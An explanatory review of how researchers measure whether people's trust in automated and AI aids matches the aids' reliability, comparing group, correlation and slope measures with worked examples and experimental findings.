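# Measuring trust calibration in AI systems: group comparisons, trust sensitivity and deviation from ideal use

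## What it means for trust to match a system's trustworthiness

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches the system's trustworthiness. The idea grew out of research on people who supervise machines, such as pilots, ships' crews and nuclear plant operators. As Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), Muir proposed a model in 1987 for calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids, and experiments followed in the 1990s. Researchers have since applied the idea to medical diagnosis, policing, investment and, most recently, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In each setting, the worry is that people may follow a poor system into error or reject help from a good one.

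Most of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is still the most common definition in research on people and AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because a person has no need to trust anything if the outcome is certain or if nobody minds how it turns out.

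Trustworthiness is a property of the system that influences a person's trust but does not determine it, as Visser, Peters and colleagues stress in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023). Some people will not trust even an excellent system, and many trust a bad one. Lee and See name three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does and how dependably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most experiments cover only performance and reduce it to reliability, the share of cases in which the system is right. Reliability is no doubt popular because it is easy to set and count, but a reliable system can still serve a purpose its users would reject.

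Trust can exceed a system's trustworthiness or fall short of it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, give an everyday example of each. Someone who keeps following a navigation system when its directions are clearly inappropriate over-trusts it, while someone who wrongly disregards an autopilot's warning under-trusts it. Lee and See begin with workplace examples. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

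### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw the relationship as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below. (They write "distrust" for the region below the line. Visser and colleagues argue for keeping that word for active suspicion, which a person can feel alongside trust.)

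Appropriate trust requires more than good calibration in this sense. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three aids are right in 50%, 70% and 90% of cases, and trust can also be measured in percentages. A user who trusts them at 68%, 70% and 72% has the right average but barely distinguishes between them, trusting the worst aid 18 points too much and the best 18 points too little. A second user, who trusts them at 30%, 50% and 70%, distinguishes between them by the right amounts but trusts each one 20 points too little. The correlation between trust and reliability is 1 for both users, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would miss both faults.

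Specificity concerns what a person's trust is attached to. Functional specificity is high when trust follows the capability of a particular component or mode, and low when one level of trust covers the whole system. Evidence is mixed on how specific people's trust is. Lee and See cite two studies in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But Wischnewski and colleagues report an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar, independent systems more often and trust them less. Lee and See had already suggested that specificity depends on the information operators receive and their goals, which may reconcile the findings.

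Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in a system's trustworthiness over time. A self-driving car may cope well on a clear road and badly in snow. A driver whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts it less when the snow begins and more when it stops. Trust tends to lag behind such changes, so a person whose trust adjusts slowly is in effect trusting the system as it was some time ago. In work that Lee and See summarise, a fault affected operators' trust most immediately after it occurred, and the effect then faded exponentially. The time constant of trust, which describes how quickly the effect fades, measures temporal specificity. The time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

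### Why trust and reliance come apart

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it the task, whatever the motive. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and it "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", because other factors affect each later step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to prefer manual control, and in one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among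 drivers in an unfamiliar one.

People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users may hand work to an automated aid to reduce their own load. Others have no alternative. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering problems written by people and by AI. The students described AI as prone to making things up and weak at mathematics, but used it heavily. One, who called it terrible at maths, explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another liked being able to check things privately, without being judged. The students trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that it exists,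 and that making an AI system more accurate would not change the reasons these students gave for using it.

An early experiment suggests the same separation. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Researchers nonetheless often read one off the other. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct as concepts but that studies measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow a system's predictions. A current example comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their participants answered reasoning questions, discussed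 five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with models that had been consistently right in 67% of cases and with models that had been consistently wrong in 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong models still persuaded them in 48% of cases. This is strong evidence of over-reliance. Jones and colleagues describe it in the language of trust, but a changed answer could equally come from a person who felt uneasy about the model and had no counter-argument ready. (They asked about trust separately, in a survey at the end.)

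Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study which measures only reliance does not measure trust. That seems right, but reliance is still worth measuring because harm usually comes from what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for treating reliance as a behavioural construct of its own. It then needs its own standard. Over-reliance and under-reliance mean using a system more or less than is ideal, so a researcher has to state what ideal use is.

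### What a measure of calibration needs

Measuring trust calibration requires a measure of the person's trust, a measure of the system's trustworthiness, and a rule for matching the two.

Most of the difficulty comes from the matching rule. The 50, 70 and 90 in the example above were on the same scale as the trust scores only by assumption. A real participant might circle 5 on a seven-point questionnaire after working with an aid that is right 80% of the time, and we can't tell from those two numbers whether 5 is too high. Wischnewski and colleagues attribute this to trust and capability lying on different latent scales, meaning scales for quantities that researchers can only infer indirectly, and conclude that the two can't be compared directly.

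Even a perfect match between trust and trustworthiness could be accidental. Someone may trust a reliable robot because it has a friendly face, and would then trust an unreliable robot with the same face just as much. For this reason Benk and Sokol, following an earlier account by Jacovi and colleagues, call trust calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A single measurement of trust cannot establish that cause. Many calibration experiments provide much stronger evidence by changing the system's reliability and checking whether trust changes with it.

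In a laboratory, trustworthiness is usually easy to measure because the experimenter decides how often the aid will fail. Benk and Sokol doubt that it is as easy elsewhere. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. That path also has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust was well calibrated on the length of the path, but the hiker had no correct answer against which to check which path was better. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires somebody who can judge whether outputs are correct and a standard of correctness that doesn't change, and that real decisions often lack both. The objection limits where researchers can measure calibration, but it hardly affects experiments on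 tasks with known answers, which provide nearly all the evidence.

Wischnewski and colleagues found three kinds of matching rule in use:

- A relative measure tests whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one.
- A correlative measure is a statistic for how closely trust and reliability move together.
- A behavioural measure scores how far a person's actual use of the system departs from ideal use.

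Relative measures were the most common, although the survey advises against them because they cannot reveal over-trust or under-trust. Behavioural measures appeared in 18 papers.

### The 2023 survey

That classification rests on a search of Google Scholar, the Association for Computing Machinery's library, Scopus and several conference proceedings, in two rounds that ended on 22 November 2022. Wischnewski and colleagues found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They included only peer-reviewed, quantitative studies of human participants, published in English. Their main criterion followed from the requirements above, and was that a study had to assess trust in some way, define or manipulate the system's ability, and match the two. They excluded experiments that compared trust with and without an explanation but gave no information about how good the system was, because nobody can tell without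 that information whether a rise in trust was good. This criterion also excluded many medical papers that aimed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do, leaving only two.

Three coders independently judged 12% of the papers and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single coder then screened the rest and recorded how each study measured calibration, so the exact counts are less reliable than the broad picture. The 96 papers contained 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Online participants came almost entirely from paid crowdsourcing panels, while 29 of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited students and only eight recruited experts. Many papers described the system only as "automated", and some used fictitious systems or had a hidden person act as the machine. The search closed eight days before OpenAI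 released ChatGPT, so the results are much more relevant to how people respond to aids of known reliability, and to how well the measures work, than to trust in the AI systems of 2026.

The studies also differ in how they assign participants to conditions. In a between-subjects design, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one condition. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave each participant a system that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions. De Visser and colleagues, for example, had people work with a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%. A mixed design combines the two. An experimenter could assign people to separate groups, then change the system's reliability partway through for some of the groups. The survey included 49 papers with between-subjects designs, 25 with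 within-subjects designs and 22 with mixed designs.

Between-subjects experiments are shorter, and participants cannot carry over what they learned in one condition to the next. But people differ in how readily they trust machines, which makes differences between groups harder to detect. A within-subjects design compares each person with themselves, though participants may notice what the experimenter is varying. It can also show whether a given person's trust changes when the system's reliability does, which a purely between-subjects experiment cannot. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little, a difference that group averages would have hidden.

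## Experiments that compare people using more and less reliable systems

Wischnewski and colleagues describe the relative measure as ordinal matching, since it matches trust to reliability only by rank.

The experimenter first decides how often each version of the system will fail. Participants usually judge a series of items, such as emails or X-ray images, with scripted advice from a simulated aid. An aid with 60% reliability gives the right answer on 30 of 50 items. Some researchers instead vary the conditions the system operates in. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, Helldin and colleagues had people drive an automated car in a simulator and used snow to obscure the view, which affected how reliably the car could drive.

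Next, the researcher assigns participants to versions, at random if each person will use only one, and lets them work with the system. Participants then rate their trust on a questionnaire or a single slider. The researcher averages the ratings for each version and compares the averages, usually by analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the group averages by the variation among individuals within the groups. The ratio, F, is around 1 when reliability makes no difference to trust, and it grows as the averages move apart. A large F does not show which version people trusted more, so the researcher also has to check the order of the averages. If people trusted the more reliable version more, the researcher calls their trust calibrated.

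### A worked example

Suppose three users each rate an aid from 0 to 100 after using versions of it that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time.

| User | Trust at 60% reliability | Trust at 75% reliability | Trust at 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 67 | 83 |

An experiment might have 90 people, 30 for each version, with a third of every group rating the aid as A would, a third as B would and a third as C would. The averages would be the same as in the table. The mean square between groups, a measure of how far apart the averages lie, would be 8,333, and the mean square within groups would be 354. F would therefore be about 23.5, well above the 3.1 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

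But if the ratings and reliability are on the same scale, a perfectly calibrated user would give ratings of 60, 75 and 90. A over-trusts the weakest version by 20 points and the middle one by 10, and is right only about the best. B under-trusts all three by 30 points. C under-trusts the weakest version by 20 points and over-trusts the best by 10. The averages make this look like mild under-trust because over-trust and under-trust partly cancel out. At 60% reliability, the average rating is only 10 points too low, but users are off by an average of 23 points.

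### Phishing emails, baggage and automated cars

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people tried to identify phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages designed to steal information, with help from an automated detector that was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The experiments also varied the difficulty of the task, whether participants were told how reliable the detector was, and whether they received feedback. Reliability strongly affected how well people did, though the benefit of a better detector seemed to depend on how hard the emails were. Feedback improved calibration on both subjective and objective measures of trust, while a description of the detector's reliability increased only subjective trust. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have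 missed that difference and might have concluded that telling people a number works as well as letting them see results.

In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop and colleagues had 225 participants search for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another and stayed at 80% for the third. If participants' trust matched the aid's current reliability, it would differ between the groups at first and be the same in all three by the end.

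The main finding was that people who expected automation to be trustworthy (the optimists) responded more to changes in reliability, in both directions. *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation* (Pop, 2013), a thesis describing 176 participants in the same task, traced the effect to how people explained the aid's errors, with the optimists blaming the situation rather than the aid. In the later work, the difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants took to be the cause of the errors. A bigger response was not always better, as Wischnewski and colleagues report that the optimists' trust was more appropriate than other people's after reliability rose, but not after it fell.

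Wischnewski and colleagues describe a third example, from automated driving. Kraus and colleagues told people about an automated driving system's reliability and reputation before they used it. People trusted the more reliable system more, as the relative test requires, but a poorer reputation also lowered their trust. Participants with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, made more use of the reliability information. If the researchers had only compared trust in the more and less reliable systems, the results would have met the relative test, but the researchers would have missed the influence of reputation and the differences between participants.

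### What passing the test leaves open

The survey's main objection to relative measures is that people can trust a good system more than a bad one and still trust both too little or both too much, as User B does.

This happens in real experiments too. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that people generally distinguish more reliable systems from less reliable ones, but some studies, including one by Jensen and colleagues, found that people over-trusted unreliable systems and under-trusted reliable ones. They trusted the reliable systems more, but by less than they should have. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a different error, in which people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and are shocked by each mistake. Either error can leave the group averages in the right order, so a relative measure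 cannot show which error is more common.

A significant difference can also be small. In the first section, the imaginary user's trust in three very different aids varied by only four points. With enough participants like that user, an analysis of variance would still show a significant difference in the right order. The size of the difference is more informative than its significance, but without a common scale nobody can say how large it should be.

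The result also depends on which reliability levels the experimenter chooses. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is less than roughly 70 to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than having no aid. An experiment that compares a 60% reliable aid with a 90% reliable one may therefore be comparing an aid that hinders people with one that helps them. If people trust the more reliable aid more, that is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that they could tell 80% from 90%.

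The more reliable system may not deserve more trust, because a single reliability percentage doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a later experiment by Chen and colleagues in which false alarms reduced perceived trustworthiness more than misses did. Suppose one aid is right 80% of the time and errs only by raising false alarms, while another is right 75% of the time and errs only by missing things. People who trusted the second aid more would fail the relative test. Their ranking could still be sensible if false alarms wasted a lot of their time and misses did little harm, but it would be a serious mistake if misses were dangerous.

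Finally, a relative measure compares groups without scoring any one of them. In *Trust in automated systems the effect of automation level on trust calibration* (Walliser, 2011), 30 participants used an automated identification system to identify friendly and enemy personnel in video from a simulated drone. Participants were better calibrated when the system was less accurate. A researcher could not find this by asking only whether people trusted the more accurate system more, because it requires a separate measure of how well trust matched accuracy at each level.

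### The same groups can pass and then fail

The timing of trust ratings can matter as much as the choice of reliability levels. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to decide whether images contained more orange or more blue, with the colors split 51 to 49. An automated assistant made a recommendation for each image, and participants then learned the correct answer. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points every 50 images. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

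The group that began with the reliable assistant trusted its assistant more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as reliability changed. In the first block of images, the group with the better assistant had higher trust, so a researcher comparing the groups would have concluded that trust was calibrated. In the last block, the more trusting group was using an assistant that was right half the time, while the other group was using a perfect one, so the same comparison would have shown that trust was not calibrated.

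Holland and Neyedli report the difference between the groups as F(1, 452) = 28.1. The second number in the brackets reflects how many independent observations the analysis assumes, and 452 is a lot for two groups that total 80 people. This suggests that the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

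Researchers can also give both groups equally reliable systems. In an experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues summarise, people whose aid had declined from perfect to 80% reliability perceived it as less reliable than did people whose aid had been at 80% all along. Since both aids were now 80% reliable, at least one group was wrong. Researchers can detect this error without putting trust and reliability on one scale, although they cannot tell from the comparison which group made it.

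### When the groups do not differ

An experiment that finds no significant difference in trust between a better system and a worse one may have had too few participants to detect one, so the result alone doesn't show that people are poorly calibrated. In the worked example, nine people (one of each type for each version) would produce the same averages as 90, but F would be only 1.6, and it would need to exceed 5.1 to be significant.

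Other explanations are harder to rule out. Participants may not have noticed the difference in reliability, or may have thought it too small to matter. The rating question may not have detected a real change in trust.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) had this problem with a similar colour task. The study recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, excluding those whose own accuracy was so low that they probably weren't paying attention. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, with no feedback. Reliability again rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

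Both groups saw the same six levels, so calibrated people should show equal average trust over the whole session. Calibration should instead appear as trust rising in one group and falling in the other, which did not happen (F = 0.47, p = 0.74). However, when participants disagreed with the aid, how often they switched to its answer did change differently in the two groups (F = 6.21, p < 0.001). Switching tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse, but the trend within each group was not significant by itself.

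Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it. This is plausible, but the pattern could have another cause. When an aid gets worse, the user is right in a larger share of their disagreements with it. If people feel surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, they will switch to the aid's answer less often even if they don't notice that it has become less reliable. Trust ratings may therefore have stayed steady because participants did not notice the change, rather than because they noticed it and trusted the aid anyway.

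In Holland and Neyedli's study, participants' trust did not follow the aid's reliability, even though they learned the correct answer after every image. According to Holland and colleagues, Rittenberg and colleagues used an earlier version of the task without feedback and found that trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

### Explanations and other interventions

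Many researchers want to know whether an intervention, such as explaining the system's advice, improves calibration. The simplest experiment, in which two groups use the same system and only one gets explanations, cannot answer this, even if the researcher knows how reliable the system is. Suppose that average trust in an aid that is 70% reliable is 55 on a questionnaire without explanations and 70 with them. The explanations may have corrected under-trust, but if a score of 55 already represents too much trust in such an aid, they made calibration worse.

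An experiment is more informative if it also varies reliability, so that some people in each group, with or without explanations, use a good system and others use a bad one. If explanations raise trust in both systems by ten points, they have made the systems more persuasive without helping people tell which is better. If they instead raise trust in the better system from 70 to 80 and lower trust in the worse one from 60 to 45, the gap in trust grows from 10 points to 35. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of explanations depends on the system's reliability.

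An interaction of this kind is much better evidence that an intervention helps people distinguish between systems. It does not prove that calibration improved, because the gap may already have been wide enough, as it is for user C. An interaction can also be an artefact of the scale. If people already rate the better system at 95 out of 100, an explanation can hardly raise that rating, even if it increases their trust.

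Wang and colleagues, whose work Wischnewski and colleagues review, found that explanations helped people using unreliable systems but not people using very reliable ones. An experiment with only a very reliable system would have suggested that explanations were useless.

A driving study by Khastgir and colleagues, also in the 2023 survey, is harder to interpret. Telling people about an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations increased their trust in both high-capability and low-capability vehicles. People who had this information also had fewer accidents with the low-capability vehicle. Perhaps they trusted it more because they knew when to take over, in which case the extra trust was well founded. Without the accident counts, the information would look like persuasion, and the increased trust in the low-capability vehicle would look dangerous.

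### The case for comparing groups

The best defence of the relative measure comes from the causal account of trust in the first section. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in relation to a contract, which is something specific the person expects the system to do, such as give accurate diagnoses. Trust is warranted if changing the system's ability to keep to that contract would change the person's trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

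An experiment that varies reliability comes close to directly testing whether reliability affects trust. When the experimenter assigns people to systems at random, the groups differ systematically only in how reliable their systems are, so a difference in trust beyond what chance would produce must come from the difference in reliability.

Researchers can use the same method to look for unwarranted trust by keeping reliability fixed and changing something irrelevant to it. Wischnewski and colleagues cite findings by de Visser and colleagues that people placed more trust in more human-like systems. They count this as unwarranted trust because a human-like appearance does not make a system more reliable. They treat the effect of reputation in Kraus and colleagues' work in the same way. A good reputation may be real evidence of reliability outside the laboratory, but not when an experimenter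 invents it and assigns it regardless of how the system performs. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, whether trust is warranted depends on the contract, so trust based on a human-like appearance would be warranted if the contract included that appearance.

The causal defence does not remove the survey's objection, because trust can be partly warranted and still excessive. User A's rating rises by ten points as the aid's reliability rises from 60% to 90%, so reliability has some effect on A's trust, but it does not explain why A gives even the weakest version 80. Group averages can also differ when many people do not respond to reliability at all, provided that enough others do.

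## Repeated measurements of how trust follows reliability

To find out which people respond to a system's reliability, researchers have to measure each person's trust several times while reliability changes. Wischnewski and colleagues cite 11 papers that measured calibration by correlating trust with capability, treating a higher correlation as better calibration. One of them, *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), studied trust sensitivity, its term for how much a person's trust changes when the system's reliability changes. Sensitivity differs from correlation, and a person can do well on both and still trust the system too much or too little.

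### Correlation, slope and offset

Suppose a person uses an aid at several levels of reliability, R, and rates their trust, T, at each level, both on a scale from 0 to 100. R̄ and T̄ are their averages, and Σ means the sum over all levels.

- Correlation: r = Σ(R − R̄)(T − T̄) / √[Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(T − T̄)²]
- Slope: b = Σ(R − R̄)(T − T̄) / Σ(R − R̄)²
- Offset: d = T̄ − R̄

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the ratings follow a straight line, regardless of its steepness. The slope measures trust sensitivity, the number of points trust rises for each extra point of reliability. The offset is how far the person's trust lies above or below reliability on average. A perfectly calibrated person has a correlation of 1, a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

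The table below shows the results for the three imaginary users of the previous section and a fourth, D, who rates the 60%, 75% and 90% reliable versions at 70, 55 and 100. The last column gives the typical error, the square root of the average squared gap between trust and reliability.

| User | Correlation | Slope | Offset | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | +10 | 12.9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −30 | 30.0 |
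| C | 1 | 2 | −5 | 13.2 |
| D | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 14.1 |

A researcher who looked only at correlations would rate A, B and C as perfect. The slope alone would make B look perfect, although B trusts every version 30 points too little. The offset alone would hide most of C's error, because under-trust in the weakest version partly cancels out over-trust in the best. D has a perfect slope and offset but misjudges every version, and only the correlation shows this.

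When trust and reliability are measured on the same scale, the average squared gap between them is exactly the sum of the three faults, d² + (b − 1)²V + E. Here V is the variance of the reliability levels (150 in this example) and E is the variance of the ratings around the person's own line. The sum is 100 + 67 + 0 = 167 for A and 25 + 150 + 0 = 175 for C. A and C are about equally far from perfect calibration, but A's trust changes too little with reliability and C's changes too much.

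Unless trust and reliability are measured on a common scale, the offset is meaningless. The slope can still show that one person's trust responds twice as strongly as another's, but not whether either responds by the right amount. The correlation stays the same when a researcher stretches or shifts either scale, which is probably part of its appeal.

The correlation between trust and reliability depends on the range of reliability tested. Suppose a person's trust is right on average but varies randomly around the right value, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over many ratings, the correlation would be about 0.86 if the aid's reliability ran from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and about 0.49 if it ran from 80% to 95% in steps of five. The person is equally well calibrated in both cases, so correlations from experiments with different ranges are not comparable.

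### Correlations within and across people

Researchers can also calculate the correlation between trust and reliability across people who have each used only one version of a system. In the previous section's imaginary experiment, that correlation would be 0.59, even though each of the 90 people would have a correlation of 1 if they used all three versions. It is lower because people differ in how much they trust the aid at the same level of reliability.

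With only a few people, the correlation across people can even have the opposite sign to the correlation within each person. If A used only the 60% version, C only the 75% version and B only the 90% version, their ratings would be 80, 70 and 60. The correlation across people would be −1, although each of them would trust a better version more.

The correlation across people can still help predict how much a new user will trust an aid of known reliability, but it can't show whether any particular user's trust follows reliability. Researchers who put everyone's repeated ratings into a single correlation mix the relationship across people with the relationship within each person. They can avoid this by first subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings and their average reliability level from their reliability levels, but this also removes the offset, which they then have to report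 separately.

### Does trust sensitivity predict performance?

Merritt and colleagues asked 155 students to search X-ray images of luggage with an automated screener. During the session, the screener's accuracy rose from 80% to 95% in steps of five percentage points for some students and fell from 95% to 80% in the same steps for others. They measured calibration in three ways. Perceptual accuracy was how close a student's estimate of the screener's reliability was to the actual figure at one point in time. Perceptual sensitivity was how much that estimate changed when the actual reliability changed, and trust sensitivity was how much the student's trust changed.

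Students who were aware of which way the aid's accuracy was changing did better on all three measures. But the measures were only weakly related to how well students used the aid. Only perceptual accuracy was significantly associated with task performance and with spotting the aid's errors. Together, the three measures accounted for 9% of the variance in performance and 4% of the variance in error-spotting. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a report of a later experiment with automated advice, cites the study as evidence that people's trust may not predict whether they can detect an aid's failures.

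The weak links may mean that calibration matters less than researchers had assumed, but several features of the experiment could have produced them even if calibration matters a good deal.

Random variation in trust ratings makes each student's fitted slope uncertain. If the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a slope fitted to one rating at each of Merritt and colleagues' four reliability levels has a standard error of 0.89. A student whose true slope was 1 would then have about a one in eight chance of appearing to trust the aid less as it improved. With six levels from 50% to 100%, the standard error would be 0.24.

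Noise of this size hides real associations. If students' true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with performance, the measured slopes would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with performance and account for 4% of its variance instead of 16%. The actual noise may have been smaller, particularly if the researchers averaged several ratings at each level, but the four levels are so close together that even small errors in the ratings could distort the slopes.

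The changes may also have been hard to notice. According to the review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* by reanalysing an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. After participants got used to the aid, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points for 100 trials, with no warning. Participants pressed a button if they decided the aid had become less reliable.

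Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's reliability would have to drop for half of the participants to have pressed the button by a given trial. After 20 trials, the drop was 18 points for the aid that started at 75% and 16 points for the aid that started at 90%. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 and 4.6 points. The 20-trial estimates are extrapolations, since no actual drop exceeded ten points. The 100-trial estimates overstate how well participants detected declines, because people often pressed the button when nothing had changed. In the same model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a nonexistent decline by trial 100 with a 75% reliable aid, and a 9% chance with a 90% reliable one. So even people watching for a five-point change need a long time to notice it and often get it wrong. Merritt and colleagues' students had an easier task, because reliability changed by 15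 points over the whole session, but each step was only five points.

Another possibility is that students had little to gain from adjusting their trust. Merritt and colleagues' four reliability levels were all above about 70 to 75%, the threshold below which an aid can leave people worse off. A student who was less accurate than the aid at every level would have done best to follow it at both 80% and 95%, so even perfectly adjusted trust would have given them no reason to act differently. Students also could not have identified the aid's wrong answers from its overall reliability, so the weak link with error-spotting is not very surprising.

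Merritt and colleagues warn that highly sensitive people may overreact to changes in reliability and so make poor decisions about when to rely on the aid. User C, with a slope of 2, is such a person. If performance is best at a slope of 1 and worse on either side, the correlation between slope and performance can be zero even though calibration affects performance. For example, if people with slopes of 0, 1 and 2 score 70, 80 and 70 on the task, the correlation is zero. The distance between each person's slope and 1 would predict performance better, but calculating it requires a common scale for trust and reliability.

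### Falling trust in an improving aid

*Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, *Human Factors*, 2024) tested a much wider range of reliability, from 50% to 100%. The experiment, at Dalhousie University, was the forerunner of the two colour-judging studies in the previous section. It had 98 participants, 300 images and the same two groups, one with an improving aid and one with a declining aid. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

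*Most people don't trust automation*, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab's account of the study on the university's website, reports that trust in the improving aid kept falling through all 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect. This first result puzzled the researchers, who suggest that people learned early on that the aid's advice was poor and then stopped checking whether it was improving. They add that, without feedback, these people could not have known that it was.

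People probably did not stop using the aid altogether. As Holland and colleagues note, participants' performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability in both groups, which suggests that they still took its advice at least some of the time. They may have followed it without paying attention to how good it was.

### Order effects

An experiment with only the declining aid would have suggested that trust was calibrated, because trust fell as reliability fell. Suppose people get tired of an aid, and their trust drops from 70 to 60 in two-point steps over six blocks of trials, regardless of the aid's reliability. If reliability falls from 100% to 50% over the same blocks, the correlation between trust and reliability is 1 and the slope is 0.2. If reliability rises from 50% to 100%, the correlation is −1 and the slope is −0.2. Reliability has no effect on trust in either case, but only the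 average of the two groups' slopes, which is zero, shows this.

Using both orders, as Merritt and colleagues and the Dalhousie researchers did, protects the average from a steady drift of this kind. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to go further and randomise the order for each participant. In their computer game, people will share a sorting task with a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and will rate their trust in it after every 20 pieces. The wide range should make differences easy to notice. But each participant still goes through the levels in only one order, so any drift in a person's trust will affect their slope. Randomising the order therefore helps much less with individual results, which are the main reason for using the measure, than with group results.

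Order can also matter. Yu, Conway and colleagues found that trust changed more slowly as users became more familiar with the system, so a change in reliability near the start of a session should affect trust more than the same change near the end. A single slope for the whole session would average these two effects.

### Slow recovery after errors

Errors usually reduce trust more than correct answers raise it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while the automatic pump worked and dropped sharply after each of the two trials in which it failed.

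Yang and colleagues also found that an aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, this time with an aid that failed much more often. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again and learned whether their final choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers calculated the change since the previous trial.

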